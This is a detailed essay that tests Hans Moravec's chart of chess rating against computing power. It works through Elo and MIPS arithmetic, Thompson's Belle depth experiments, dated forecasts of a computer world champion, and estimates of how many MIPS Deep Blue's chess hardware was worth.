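# Deep Blue and later chess engines scored against Moravec's curve of chess rating by computing power

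## What Moravec's chess chart shows and what he claimed from it

Computer chess is nearly as old as the electronic computer. Its best-known event came in May 1997, when Deep Blue, a special-purpose IBM machine, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov 3½ to 2½ in a six-game match. Kasparov won the first game, lost the second, drew the next three and resigned the last.

By December of that year, Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had used the match in a broader argument about machine intelligence. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) argued that machines gain abilities about as fast as researchers get access to faster hardware, and estimated that matching a whole human brain would take 100 million MIPS (million instructions per second). He based that estimate mostly on the eye. His second piece of evidence was a chart of forty years of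 chess machines, which improved from hopeless play to the world champion's level as their computing power grew.

The history up to 1997 can only partly show whether chess strength followed computing power as Moravec's chart shows, and whether it still does. The curve also implies how strong every chess program written since should be, given its computing power, and the speed of the hardware those programs ran on is much easier to establish than the speed of Deep Blue's.

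Chess carried particular weight for Moravec because it had funding for computing power that most AI research lacked. Between 1960 and 1990, general computer power grew a hundred-thousandfold, yet the typical artificial intelligence program of 1990 still ran at about 1 MIPS because budgets had shrunk and more researchers shared them. IBM, Control Data, AT&T, Cray and Intel all sponsored chess at various times, largely for publicity, and the best programs ran on supercomputers or purpose-built machines. A companion chart in Moravec's book *ROBOT* (1998) marks the chess machines with knights, which stand out against thirty years of flat computing power in the rest of the field. Chess is therefore close to being the only public record of what AI would have done with more computing power.

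### The rating scale

Chess players measure strength with the Elo system, which rests on a single idea. Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, states it as an axiom: a given difference in rating corresponds to a given share of the points in a series of games. (Kenneth Regan is a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo and an International Master.) If player A has rating Ra and player B has rating Rb, A's expected score per game is

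E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

with a win counting 1 and a draw ½. Equal players expect 0.5 each. A player with a 200-point advantage expects about 0.76, and one with a 400-point advantage about 0.91.

The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so a rating has meaning only within the pool of players who earned their ratings against one another. Programs that play only other programs form a separate pool, and their ratings can't be compared with human ratings until enough games link the two pools. The formula also makes Elo a logarithmic scale, on which every 400 points multiplies the odds, E/(1 − E), by ten. If a plot of rating against the logarithm of computing power is a straight line, each doubling of power therefore multiplies the odds by the same factor.

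For a single event there is the performance rating, the rating whose expected score equals the score the player actually made. With p as the share of points won,

performance rating = average opponent rating + 400 · log₁₀(p/(1 − p))

Suppose a machine scores 3 out of 4 against opponents who average 2,500. Then p/(1 − p) is 3, its logarithm is 0.477, and the performance rating is 2,500 + 191 = 2,691. With half a point less, the rating would have been 2,589, and with half a point more, 2,838. One draw in place of a win lowers the rating by 100 points or more. A perfect score makes p/(1 − p) infinite, so the formula gives no usable rating and rating officials have to adjust it.

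Early chess machines played few rated games against people. By Regan's count, all the notable human–computer matches under tournament conditions over forty years total in the low hundreds of games, with at most a dozen for any major version of a machine. The United States Chess Federation labels a rating "provisional" if it is based on 25 games or fewer. By that standard, many of the ratings on any chart of early machines are provisional, and an error of a hundred points in one of them would not be surprising.

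A beginner's rating is roughly 600 to 800. Players call someone rated 2,200 or higher a "master", and the grandmaster title requires 2,500. Only eleven people, the first of them Kasparov, had reached 2,800 when Regan wrote.

### The computing-power scale

MIPS looks like the simpler of the two scales, but it is the shakier one. Nordhaus (2001), in *The Progress of Computing*, a study of computer performance since the nineteenth century, gives the basic definition:

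MIPS = clock rate / (cycles per instruction × 10⁶)

A computer that executes 10 million instructions in two seconds runs at 5 MIPS (million instructions per second). But instructions differ in how much work they do. A division takes more work than an addition, a long word carries more information than a short one, and processors with a reduced instruction set need more instructions to finish the same job. Engineers therefore timed a standard test program and compared the result with that of a reference machine, Digital Equipment Corporation's VAX 11/780, which is rated at 1 MIPS by convention. One MIPS in this sense is the speed of a VAX 11/780, however many instructions the newer machine needs to do the same work.

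In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Moravec explained that MIPS was only "a convenient common notation" and that his figures for recent machines came from suites of benchmark programs. He counted one unit of the Spec-92 suite as 1 MIPS, one unit of Spec-95 as 40, and one unit of MacBench as 0.66. These suites test memory and cache as well as arithmetic, and he found that they usually agreed to within a factor of two.

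No such suite exists for the machines of the 1940s and 1950s. For those Moravec had an older formula, which Nordhaus reproduces from the 1988 book *Mind Children*:

power = (6 + log₂(memory) + word length) / ((7 × addition time + multiplication time)/8)

The numerator approximates the information, in bits, that one operation yields. The denominator is the average time per operation in a program that does seven additions for every multiplication. The formula's great advantage is that memory size, word length, addition time and multiplication time are on record for nearly every computer since 1940. Nordhaus found that estimates for early machines still differed by as much as a factor of three.

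A factor of three is tolerable on a chart that spans a factor of ten million. Anders Sandberg, one of the commentators on the paper, made the more worrying point that MIPS probably works well for comparing similar programs on similar machines but may be of little use for comparing very different systems. Moravec's argument needs comparisons of the second kind, between a desktop computer, a cabinet of chess chips and a brain.

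The problem is most acute for the chess chips, because they do not execute ordinary instructions. Moravec rated a special-purpose machine by the power of the smallest general-purpose computer that could emulate it. *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998), a web preview of a chapter of the book, gives two figures for Deep Blue. Its general-purpose part could do about a thousand MIPS, while its chips chose chess moves like a computer of 3 million MIPS. Moravec calculated the second figure from the number of positions examined per second and the number of instructions an ordinary program executes for each. He uses only this larger figure, 3,000 times the other, in his chess argument.

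### How a chess program uses its speed

A chess program of the Deep Blue era combines search with an evaluation function, which scores a single position without looking ahead. A pawn is usually worth 100, a knight or bishop 300 to 350, a rook about 500 and a queen 850 to 1,000, with corrections for king safety, piece mobility and pawn structure. The search tries every legal move, then every reply, then every answer to that reply, to a fixed depth measured in plies, where one ply is a move by one side. The program evaluates each position at that depth. It then works back to the current position, assuming that each side always picks its best move, and plays the move with the best score.

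A typical chess position has 30 to 40 legal moves, so at 35 moves a turn an eight-ply search would visit more than two trillion positions. Alpha-beta search avoids most of them with no loss of accuracy. Suppose the program has found a move that guarantees it a value of 3, and the first reply it examines to a second move limits that move's value to 2. The opponent may have an even better reply, but the second move is already worse than the first, so the program drops it without examining the other replies. If the program tries good moves early, the number of positions falls to about its square root, which for eight plies is 1.5 million. Each further ply then multiplies the work by about 6 instead of 35.

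If each extra ply adds about the same number of rating points and takes six times as much computing, then rating rises linearly with the logarithm of computing power. In the early 1980s, Ken Thompson of Bell Labs tested how many points a ply adds by matching his chess machine Belle against itself at different depths. Regan reports that each extra ply added about 200 points. A sixfold increase is about 2.6 doublings, so Belle gained about 77 points per doubling of speed. In a follow-up experiment, Thompson and Joe Condon found that the gains shrank beyond depth 7.

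The same pattern appears outside chess. *The Importance of (Exponentially More)* (2022) examines computer chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, and finds that linear improvements in outcomes took exponential increases in computing power. Computing power explains between 49% and 94% of the improvement across these fields, which at the low end leaves about half to other factors.

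### The chart

The chart appears on page 71 of Moravec's *ROBOT* (1998), under the title "Agony to ecstasy". According to the accompanying description, computer chess rose steadily from a rating of 800 in 1956, labeled "infant", to over 2,700 in 1997, labeled "world champion". In the caption, Moravec credits several causes: a handful of good ideas that survived trial and error, a growing store of opening and endgame positions worked out in advance, better adjustment of the scores that programs give to positions, and "especially" a ten-millionfold increase in the number of move sequences the machines could explore. He thus attributes most of the improvement, but not all of it, to hardware.

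The caption measures the growth in power in move sequences and gives no MIPS figures, but the two measures are consistent. Dividing Deep Blue's 3 million MIPS by the caption's growth factor of ten million gives 0.3 MIPS for the machine at the bottom of the curve. The first full chess program, by Alex Bernstein, ran on an IBM 704, a vacuum-tube computer that Moravec's paper rates at "a good fraction of a MIPS". This match suggests that Moravec treated the work per position as roughly constant over the forty years.

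It is harder to establish which machines Moravec plotted and what evidence he used. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of AI progress, reads the lowest point as a machine of about 800 Elo in 1957. It takes this to be the Bernstein program, which Moravec said "played atrociously". AI Impacts looked for the sources of Moravec's ratings and found none. It also notes that other writers commonly rate the programs of the 1950s and 1960s between 800 and 1,200. At the upper end, Regan identifies Deep Thought II, a forerunner of Deep Blue, with an 11-ply search and a rating near 2,700 in 1991 and 1994, and then Deep Blue itself, with a 13-ply search and a rating of 2,700 to 2,750.

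These endpoints give a rough slope. Computing power grows by a factor of ten million, or a little over 23 doublings, while the rating rises about 1,900 points, so the average gain is about 82 points per doubling. A player rated 82 points above an opponent can expect to score about 62%. If the first programs deserved a rating of 1,200, the slope drops to about 65 points per doubling. Both slopes are close to what Thompson measured with Belle, which makes the overall curve believable even though its individual points lack sources.

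However, the last point, Deep Blue, falls below the line, and the whole comparison with the brain depends on it. Regan calls the plot "notably linear" up to Deep Thought II and puts Deep Blue "well under the line". Two extra plies at a factor of 6 each mean a 36-fold increase in search, or about five doublings. At 82 points per doubling, Deep Blue should have rated more than 400 points above Deep Thought II, at about 3,100. The chart puts it at most 50 points above Deep Thought II. The returns to speed may have begun to fall, or one of the two ratings may be wrong, since they are based on so few games.

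Later estimates of the gain per doubling are also lower. Regan (2014), in *The New Chess World Champion*, recalls that ten years earlier people thought a doubling of speed added 50 points, and puts the current estimate closer to 30. With a 50-point gain, the faster copy of a program would score 57% against the slower one, and with a 30-point gain it would score 54%. These estimates are not directly comparable with the chart's 82 points, because they isolate the effect of speed, while the chart's slope also includes the effect of everything programmers learned between 1956 and 1997. The difference could come from diminishing returns or from forty years of better software, and the chart alone cannot separate the two.

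### The brain estimate

Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, derives his figure for the brain's computing power in three steps, without using chess. He starts from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because neuroscientists understand its function unusually well and because robot vision programs do a similar job.

1. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, each of which reports an edge or a movement in one patch of the image, about ten times a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for one such detection. A million detections, times 100 instructions, times ten per second, is a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
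2. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina.
3. If the rest of the brain computes as much per unit of volume as the retina does, the whole of it is worth 1,000 × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS.

Moravec's estimate assumes very efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons achieve together, rather than simulating each neuron. Spread over 100 billion neurons, it allows each one only 1,000 instructions per second, which he concedes is probably too few to simulate a real neuron.

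Of the three steps, scaling by volume is the most open to argument. Moravec gives the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. A full square centimetre at that thickness is 0.05 cubic centimetres, which would make the brain 30,000 times as large, so his factor of 100,000 assumes a retina well under the stated limit. The choice to scale by volume at all matters much more. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, describes how his estimate of the brain's computing power changed. In the early 1970s he compared switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits and got a trillion operations per second, or 1 million MIPS. In the mid-1980s he started from the retina but scaled up by the number of neurons, and got 10 million MIPS. For *ROBOT* he kept the retina but scaled by volume, reasoning that neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than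 those in the retina, and got 100 million MIPS.

In the peer commentary, Sandberg objected to the change. He argued that retinal and brain tissue differ too much in structure to compare by volume, and that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. He concluded that Moravec's figure might be too small by one or two orders of magnitude, but his own arithmetic gives a lower figure, between 1 and 10 million MIPS. He also made a second estimate, assuming 100 million columns of cells in the cortex, each connected to 1% of the others, with about 100 spikes a second along each link and one instruction per spike. The total is 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure.

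Moravec answered that volume is the better guide because evolution can make two small neurons as easily as one twice the size, with the same material and energy, and so should get the most computation out of each unit of volume. He also allowed that the retina might be untypical. Vision is so important, and the retina has to be so thin, that evolution may have packed it more densely than other tissue, which would make 100 million MIPS too high, or the need for transparency may have limited its density, which would make the figure too low. This is a fair answer, but the estimate could still be wrong by a factor of ten or more in either direction, which explains why Moravec wanted a check that didn't depend on the eye.

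Moravec used Deep Blue to check his retina-based estimate that the brain has the power of a 100 million MIPS computer. Deep Blue ran at 3 million MIPS, about 3% of that (1/30 in the paper), and played about as well as Kasparov. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov, "but hardly anyone else", could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of 3%. The brain did not evolve for chess, and most of what it does is no use in the game. If Kasparov's efficiency was 3%, the match result agrees with the estimate, but Moravec gives no measurement of that efficiency. If he had kept the 1980s estimate based on neuron count, Kasparov would have needed an efficiency of 30% to fit the same result.

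### The four claims

Moravec's caption and the paper around it contain four claims that later evidence can test.

1. **Rating rises steadily with computing power.** The chart puts the rise at roughly 65 to 82 points per doubling, depending on where one starts it. Later programs on hardware of known speed should continue at something like that rate if the claim is right.

2. **Champion-level chess needs about 3 million MIPS.** What Moravec observed was one machine that reached the level at that power. The claim becomes interesting when one reads it as a requirement, as the comparison with Kasparov's brain seems to demand. A program that played at Kasparov's level on a far slower general-purpose computer would refute it.

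3. **The 3 million MIPS figure supports the brain estimate.** This depends on the claim before it and adds the 3% efficiency. It can therefore fail while the estimate of 100 million MIPS happens to be correct, since the retina argument stands or falls separately.

4. **Machines will begin to match humans in commoner skills as general-purpose computers pass Deep Blue's specialised strength.** Moravec's only date for this is "in coming decades", but his other figures narrow it. The largest supercomputers of 1998 could already do a few million MIPS, at a cost of tens of millions of dollars, so he must have meant machines that ordinary researchers and buyers could afford. He expected 100 million MIPS in home computers before 2030, with power doubling every year. Deep Blue's figure lies five doublings below that, which puts the crossing at about 2025 at the latest.

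The economist Robin Hanson questioned the fourth claim as soon as the paper appeared. He pointed out that many AI researchers had long avoided chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition precisely because they thought computing power limited progress there. They had instead chosen fields where they thought the limit was how much a program knew. If they were right, progress in chess would follow computing power, but progress in the more common skills might not. Moravec replied that most human intuition is unconscious and needs trillions of operations per second "as well as Terabytes of accumulated knowledge". When pressed on whether faster hardware would also supply the knowledge, he granted that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received enormous machines, but held that under the conditions of 1998 computing power determined the rate of progress.

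## What had been forecast before the 1997 match

Moravec's paper dates from December 1997, seven months after the match, so he already knew the result his curve had to fit. A curve fitted to known results is weaker evidence than a forecast, because a forecast could have turned out wrong. Many people had predicted when a computer would first beat the world champion, and most of them were off by years.

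### What Moravec wrote about chess before 1997

Moravec had connected chess with computer speed twenty years earlier. *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1978) reported that a program from Northwestern University had won the Minnesota Open in March 1977 against class A and expert players, the two grades below master. The program ran on a CDC Cyber 176, which he put at about 20 times the speed of earlier chess computers. A factor of 20 is a little over four doublings, or about 350 rating points on the slope of his later chart. He already believed that AI lacked speed and could have made a forecast from this result, but he used it only as an example of recent progress.

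Moravec's forecasts in the 1970s concerned human-level machines in general. In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976), he estimated that computers were a million times less powerful than nervous systems and thought the gap could close in a decade. He later told the journalist Charles Platt, who reported it in *Superhumanism*, that he had hoped for human equivalence by the mid-1980s from an array of cheap microcomputers. Around 1978 he recalculated and decided it would take another 20 years and a supercomputer. A machine equal to people at everything would presumably play good chess, but chess results alone can't test a forecast that broad.

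By the 1980s Moravec was treating chess as a skill machines already had. *Robots That Rove* (1984) mentions in passing the computers that had earlier "aced chess, geometry and calculus problems". *The Universal Robot* (1991) says that Carnegie Mellon had produced two desk-sized computers of grandmaster strength, within the top 100 players in the world, and *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994) repeats the passage almost word for word. Neither passage gives a date for a machine to reach first place. The 1994 essay does make dated forecasts based on computing power, but they are about robots. It gives each of four robot generations a decade and a computing power, from 1,000 MIPS in 2000–2010 to 30 million MIPS in 2030–2040.

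Moravec could not have predicted a date for chess from his brain estimate anyway. In the 1991 essay he puts the brain at ten trillion operations a second, or 10 million MIPS. He also says that average computers were about equal to people in narrow areas of reasoning such as chess, and a million times less capable in perception and movement. If both statements hold, an ordinary person plays chess about as well as a machine with a millionth of the brain's power. In 1997 he put Kasparov level with a machine that had one thirtieth of the brain's power. Computer speed has to double 15 times to get from the first fraction to the second. To date the champion machine in advance, Moravec would have needed to know where in that range Kasparov fell, and he got the one-thirtieth figure by dividing Deep Blue's speed by his estimate for the brain.

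That estimate also changed. The 1994 essay labels 30 million MIPS "human-scale", which would have put Kasparov's efficiency at 10%, a figure Moravec could have called just as plausible as 3%.

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec forecast hardware. He calculated that, if progress continued at the same pace, a $10 million supercomputer would match the brain's computing power before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer would do so by 2030. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, says the book's near-term projections "held up pretty well", apart from the household robots that never arrived. He cited no successful forecast of his own when he presented the chess chart in *Power and Presence*, though one would have been his best evidence. *Mind Children* or one of his many magazine articles may contain such a forecast. Judging by these essays, though, he explained the champion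 machine only after the fact.

### Forecasts with dates

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, made the earliest well-known forecast in 1957, when they predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years unless the rules barred it. On Moravec's chart, programs gained about 1,900 rating points in forty years, or roughly 47 a year. Meeting that forecast would have required about 190 a year.

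*Computer chess history* (Friedel, 2017) describes a second ten-year forecast, made in 1968 by a group of AI researchers that included John McCarthy and Donald Michie, that a computer would beat the world champion. David Levy, then Scottish champion, bet them £1,250 that no computer would win a match even against him in that time. Regan instead names Newell as the other party to the bet. Levy was a weaker opponent than the world champion, since his rating of 2,380 was that of an International Master, several hundred points below a world champion's. He won the bet in 1978.

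The margin was narrowing by then. In February 1979 Levy played an exhibition game in Hamburg against CHESS 4.8, the Northwestern program, again on a Cyber 176. By his own account he was "hopelessly lost" after 17 moves, having overlooked a queen check, but the program failed to convert its advantage and the game was drawn after 89 moves. According to Friedel's annotated score, the program examined 713,868 positions in 245 seconds, or about 2,900 a second. Levy finally lost a match to a computer in 1989, against Deep Thought, a machine begun by students at Carnegie Mellon that examined about 170 times as many positions per second as CHESS 4.8. *ComputerChess History* calls the defeat more decisive than most people had imagined.

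Strong players could be just as wrong by underestimating computers. In January 1988 a reporter asked Kasparov whether a computer would defeat a grandmaster before 2000. "No way," he replied, as Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990), the builders of Deep Thought, recalled in *Scientific American*. Their machine beat a grandmaster before the end of 1988. By February 1990 some observers expected computers to overtake the best players soon. COMPUTE!'s *Deep Thought* (1990), a short magazine report, includes a prediction by Jim Adams of the Association for Computing Machinery, made just months after Kasparov had beaten Deep Thought, that a computer would be world champion within four years.

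The best sample of expert opinion comes from the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship in Edmonton, where 43 computer scientists and strong players predicted when a program would be able to defeat the human world champion. Levy and the computer scientist Monty Newborn printed the answers in a 1991 book. *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps and Whitley, 1993), a Usenet discussion, quotes them. The mean was 2005, excluding answers of "never", and the median seems to have been 2000. Feng-hsiung Hsu, chief designer of Deep Thought and later Deep Blue, said 1994. Larry Kaufman, a strong player who worked on chess programs, said 1995. Robert Hyatt, author of the program Cray Blitz, said 2000, and Levy said 2014. David Cahlander, who had operated CHESS 4.8 in the Hamburg game, said never.

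Levy's answer is odd, because three years earlier he had plotted the ratings of chess programs from 1967 to 1985 and extended the line, which reached the world champion's level in 1994. Deep Blue won in 1997, three years after the date on his graph and 17 years before the date in his answer.

Hyatt's forecasts became less accurate as the match approached. In March 1993 he revised his forecast to 2010–2020 because, he said, programs could not judge an isolated passed pawn, one with no friendly pawns beside it and no enemy pawns able to stop it. Such a pawn wins some games and loses others, and the outcome lies too many moves ahead for a search to find. Two weeks earlier his own program had created one, tied up its pieces defending it, and been lucky to draw. Hyatt thought programs already searched deeply enough but lacked knowledge, the opposite of Moravec's later explanation. He doubted that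 Deep Blue would reach its planned 14 plies, and he expected Kasparov to survive the tactics if it did.

Steven Edwards, who also took part in the discussion, had bet $50 in 1985 that a program would reach a rating of 2,400 by the end of 1990, and won with about a year to spare. He then bet double or nothing that a computer would be champion by the end of 1995, and lost by about 17 months.

Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, used a method close to Moravec's. He told the *Information Technology Symposium* (2000) that he had worked out how many moves ahead a program must look to play at each level, compared that with the growing speed of special-purpose chess computers, and arrived at 1998. He said the calculation was in his 1990 book *The Age of Intelligent Machines*. His forecast is the closest of the dated ones, but this account relies on his recollection three years after the match.

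| Forecaster | Made in | Date for a computer champion | Error against 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | by 1967 | 30 years early |
| McCarthy, Michie and others | 1968 | by 1978 | 19 years early |
| Levy, from his graph | 1986 | 1994 | 3 years early |
| Hsu | 1989 | 1994 | 3 years early |
| Kaufman | 1989 | 1995 | 2 years early |
| Edmonton poll, apparent median | 1989 | 2000 | 3 years late |
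| Edmonton poll, mean | 1989 | 2005 | 8 years late |
| Levy, in the poll | 1989 | 2014 | 17 years late |
| Adams | 1990 | by 1994 | 3 years early |
| Kurzweil, as he recalled it | by 1990 | 1998 | 1 year late |
| Hyatt | 1993 | 2010–2020 | 13 to 23 years late |

The errors depend a little on what counts as defeating the champion. Hyatt, who had answered the poll, took the question to mean a match for the title, and in 1993 he already thought the best programs could expect to win at least one game out of 20 against Kasparov. Deep Blue won by one point in a six-game match, which is an easier test than a long title match. One participant in the Usenet discussion gave separate dates, 1996 for a single game and 2020 for a match. The first date was right, since Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a game in February 1996, though it lost that match.

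Even with that allowance, the two forecasts that extended a measured trend, Levy's graph and Kurzweil's calculation, were off by no more than three years. The worst late forecast with a stated reason, Hyatt's, was based on a list of things programs could not do. Two cases are too few to prove that extending trends works better than judgement, and Hsu and Kaufman came as close as Levy's graph without publishing any calculation. But the record favours Moravec's general idea that progress in chess was regular enough to extrapolate.

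### Thompson's experiments with Belle

A forecast from computing power also needs an estimate of how much rating a machine gains when it becomes faster. This estimate usually came from Ken Thompson's experiments, in which he matched copies of Belle against each other at different depths. The copies used the same evaluation function and differed only in how many plies they looked ahead, so any difference in their results had to come from depth.

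The gain of about 200 rating points per ply, or 77 per doubling of computing power, shrank beyond depth 7. A likely reason is that two searches one ply apart choose the same move more often as both get deeper, so the deeper search has fewer chances to gain an advantage.

The 200-point figure became a rule of thumb. In the Usenet discussion, Richard Title used it to answer someone who thought a personal computer with the new Pentium chip might beat Kasparov. Title estimated that the Pentium was four times as fast as existing machines, which would add less than one ply of search depth, so a program rated 2,400 would reach 2,600 at best. His calculation assumed that an extra ply adds as many rating points against a grandmaster as it did in games between two copies of Belle.

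An extra ply of search should produce a wider margin between two copies of one program than against people, because the copies share every misjudgement. If the evaluation function overrates an isolated passed pawn, the shallower copy overrates it too and will not exploit the mistake. The deeper copy searches nearly everything its opponent does and one ply more, so it has an unopposed advantage in every position where that ply matters. Human players have different weaknesses. A grandmaster can steer for positions that the program evaluates poorly and whose consequences lie beyond any search it can make, and an extra ply gains little there. If 200 points in self-play were worth 100 against humans, the expected score would fall from 76% to 64%.

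Self-play ratings also aren't tied to the human scale, because they include no games against people. Moravec's chart does use human-scale ratings, but its slope of about 82 points per doubling doesn't show that Belle's 77 needed no correction, because the chart includes forty years of better software, while Thompson held the software fixed. If self-play gave the true value of speed against humans, hardware alone would account for nearly the whole rise on the chart, and better software would have added almost nothing.

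### From Deep Thought's speed to a rating

One published extrapolation took the shrinking gains into account. In *Speculation*, a section of the online book *Parallel Computing Works*, Robinson (1995) forecasts in three steps how strong a chess machine could become within five years, starting from the Deep Thought of 1990, which searched 500,000 positions per second.

1. Better chips would make each processor about 30 times as fast, on the assumption that speed doubles every year for five years.
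2. Running about 1,000 such processors together would add a further factor of 250, since parallel machines lose some of their power to coordination. The total is 500,000 × 30 × 250, or 3.75 billion positions per second.
3. Above a rating of 2,500, each doubling of speed is worth about 40 points, on what Robinson calls a "naive extrapolation" of Thompson's results.

The speed-up of 7,500 times is 12.9 doublings, which adds 515 points at 40 points per doubling. Robinson puts the machine's rating "somewhere near 3000", which implies that Deep Thought started at about 2,500. If each extra ply takes six times the computation, 40 points per doubling is about 100 points per ply, half of what Thompson had measured at shallower depths.

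The hardware part of this forecast was far too optimistic. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions per second in 1997, two years after Robinson's five years had run out and only about a nineteenth of the speed he thought possible. The rating rule can still be tested at the speed Deep Blue did reach:

200 million / 500,000 = 400

log₂ 400 ≈ 8.6 doublings

2,500 + 8.6 × 40 ≈ 2,850

This rating is about what a 3½–2½ win over a player of Kasparov's rating implies, though Regan puts Deep Blue lower, at 2,700 to 2,750. Regan's range would reduce the gain to between 23 and 29 points per doubling, which includes the effect of any improvements the designers made besides speed. Applying the slope of Moravec's chart to the same 8.6 doublings gives about 3,200. Someone who extended Moravec's straight line in 1990 would therefore have overestimated Deep Blue's rating by at least 350 points, whereas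 Robinson's rule already accounted for the flattening of the curve.

Robinson put little trust in the number. He warned that such a machine would have an "extremely unbalanced style" and that the best grandmasters might still stop it with deep positional play, much as Hyatt argued in 1993. He also reminded readers of the computer scientists who had lost their bets to Levy.

The forecast date depends heavily on the rating gain per doubling of speed. Suppose a machine rated 2,500 in 1990 doubles in speed every year, as Robinson assumed for the chips alone, and needs another 300 points to reach the champion level of 2,800.

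| Gain per doubling | Doublings needed | Positions per second at 2,800 | Year reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82 points (average slope of Moravec's chart) | 3.7 | 6 million | 1993–94 |
| 40 points (Robinson) | 7.5 | 90 million | 1997 |
| 30 points (Regan's 2014 estimate) | 10 | 500 million | 2000 |

The forecasts in the three rows range from Hsu's 1994 to the median answer in the Edmonton poll. The middle row gives the right year partly because it uses round numbers. A starting rating of 2,550 for Deep Thought would move the date forward by more than a year. The speeds in the table differ by a factor of about 80, so forecasters who agreed about the growth of hardware could still disagree about how much of it a champion needed.

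## How many MIPS Deep Blue was worth

Moravec's figure of 3 million MIPS for Deep Blue multiplies the number of positions it examined per second by the number of instructions an ordinary program would need for each position. Both numbers are open to argument. The builders' papers support estimates from about 2 million to 8 million MIPS for the chess hardware, and a comparison with the fastest PC program of the time gives less than half a million.

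### The machine

Hsu (1999), who designed Deep Blue's chess chips, describes the 1997 machine as an IBM RS/6000 SP, a commercial supercomputer made of linked workstations, or nodes. It had 30 nodes with 16 custom chess chips each, 480 in all. A chip took about ten clock cycles of 40 to 50 nanoseconds to search a position, so it could search 2 to 2.5 million positions per second. Each chip had 1.5 million transistors and used about a watt of power.

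Each chip was a complete chess machine. Its move generator was an 8-by-8 grid of circuits, one per square, joined by wires that ran the way the pieces move. To find a capture, every piece of the side to move sent signals along its lines of attack, and the circuit picked the most valuable enemy piece that a signal reached. A second round of signals, running backwards from that piece, found the least valuable piece that could take it. The chip therefore generated a pawn taking a queen before a queen taking a pawn, which is the kind of ordering that alpha-beta search depends on.

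The fast stage of evaluation took one cycle and covered the large, simple terms, such as the value of each piece on its square. The slow stage took 11 cycles and scored subtler features such as pawn structure, trapped pieces and king safety. Before castling, king safety needed three assessments, one for castling to each side and one for staying in the centre. According to *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001), the chip recognised about 8,000 patterns, up from 6,400 in the machine that lost to Kasparov in 1996. At realistic search depths, only about 15% of positions needed the slow stage.

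Software on the nodes ran the upper part of the search. In a 12-ply search, one node, the master, searched the first four plies, which produced about a thousand positions. All 30 nodes then searched the next four plies, which produced about a million. The chips searched the last four plies, then followed captures and some checks until the position was calm enough to score, a step called quiescence search. Because a search tree widens so fast, the software handled less than 1% of the positions even though it controlled the first two thirds of the depth.

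The builders used that control to follow forcing lines, in which one side has few sensible replies, to a depth of about 40 plies. In their experiments, this selective search typically reduced the ordinary search depth by two plies. In three minutes, Deep Blue examined all lines to an average of 12.2 plies. Regan gives 13 and Moravec 14.

### Why the chips ran so far below their peak

At full speed, Deep Blue's 480 chips would have searched about a billion positions per second. Hsu puts the sustained speed at 200 million. Campbell and colleagues later reported a lower average of 126 million, with a maximum of 330 million, for searches of more than a minute during the 1997 match against Kasparov. The machine typically searched close to 200 million positions per second in quiet positions and about 100 million in positions full of forcing moves. Moravec's figure of 200 million is therefore nearly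 60% above the 126 million average.

Part of the loss comes from alpha-beta search, which is hard to divide among many processors. Processors assigned to later moves can't usefully start until they have the result of the first. The jobs also varied a lot in size, because a line with many captures could take far longer to search than another. To even them out, the software stopped any chip's search that passed 8,000 positions, which took about four milliseconds, and split the work again further up the tree. At 200 million positions per second, the nodes had to start at least 25,000 chip searches every second. The worker nodes could not communicate directly with one another, and the master node became the bottleneck.

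The builders had few measurements of how much this slowed the machine. A single node with 24 chips searched quiet positions 18 times as fast as one chip, but tactical positions only 7 times as fast. For the full machine, they had only indirect evidence, which suggested an efficiency of 8% in tactical positions and 12% in quiet ones. At those efficiencies, its 480 chips searched about as quickly as 38 to 58 perfectly coordinated chips would have. Hsu thought more work on the software could have made the system two to four times as fast, but the team preferred to spend its time on chess knowledge.

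### Instructions per position

Moravec's sum is short:

200 million positions × 16,000 instructions = 3.2 trillion instructions per second = 3.2 million MIPS

He rounded the result to 3 million. Moravec describes 16,000 as the average for chess programs on unaided general-purpose computers, without naming the programs.

The figure is reasonable for a popular program of the day. *Kasparov v. Deep Blue revisited* (Middleton, 1998) reposts a *BYTE* article in which the journalist Tom Halfhill gives the speed of Chessmaster 5000 as 15,000 to 20,000 positions per second, but doesn't name the computer. *General Processor Information* (Burd, 1994), a list of processor benchmarks updated until 2000, lists the 200 MHz Pentium at 5.5 on the Spec-95 integer test and the 200 MHz Pentium Pro at 8.2. At Moravec's rate of 40 MIPS per unit, those are 220 and about 330 MIPS. On machines of that class, Chessmaster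 would have executed between 11,000 and 22,000 instructions per position.

Hsu started from the chip. He estimated how many instructions a general-purpose computer would need to do everything the chip did for one position, and arrived at "up to 40,000":

200 million positions × 40,000 instructions = 8 trillion instructions per second = 8 million MIPS

This calculation treats an upper limit as an average. In his conference slides, *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, Hsu more cautiously rates one chip at 25 to 100 billion instructions per second. Dividing by the 2.5 million positions per second on the same slide gives 10,000 to 40,000 instructions per position, a range that includes Moravec's 16,000.

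Hsu doesn't explain what separates the two ends of his range. The positions that needed the most instructions may be those that went through the slow evaluation. If 15% of positions took 40,000 instructions and the rest took 10,000, the average would be 14,500, which is very close to Moravec's figure. This is a guess, but it shows how two people could differ by a factor of 2.5 while agreeing about the work involved.

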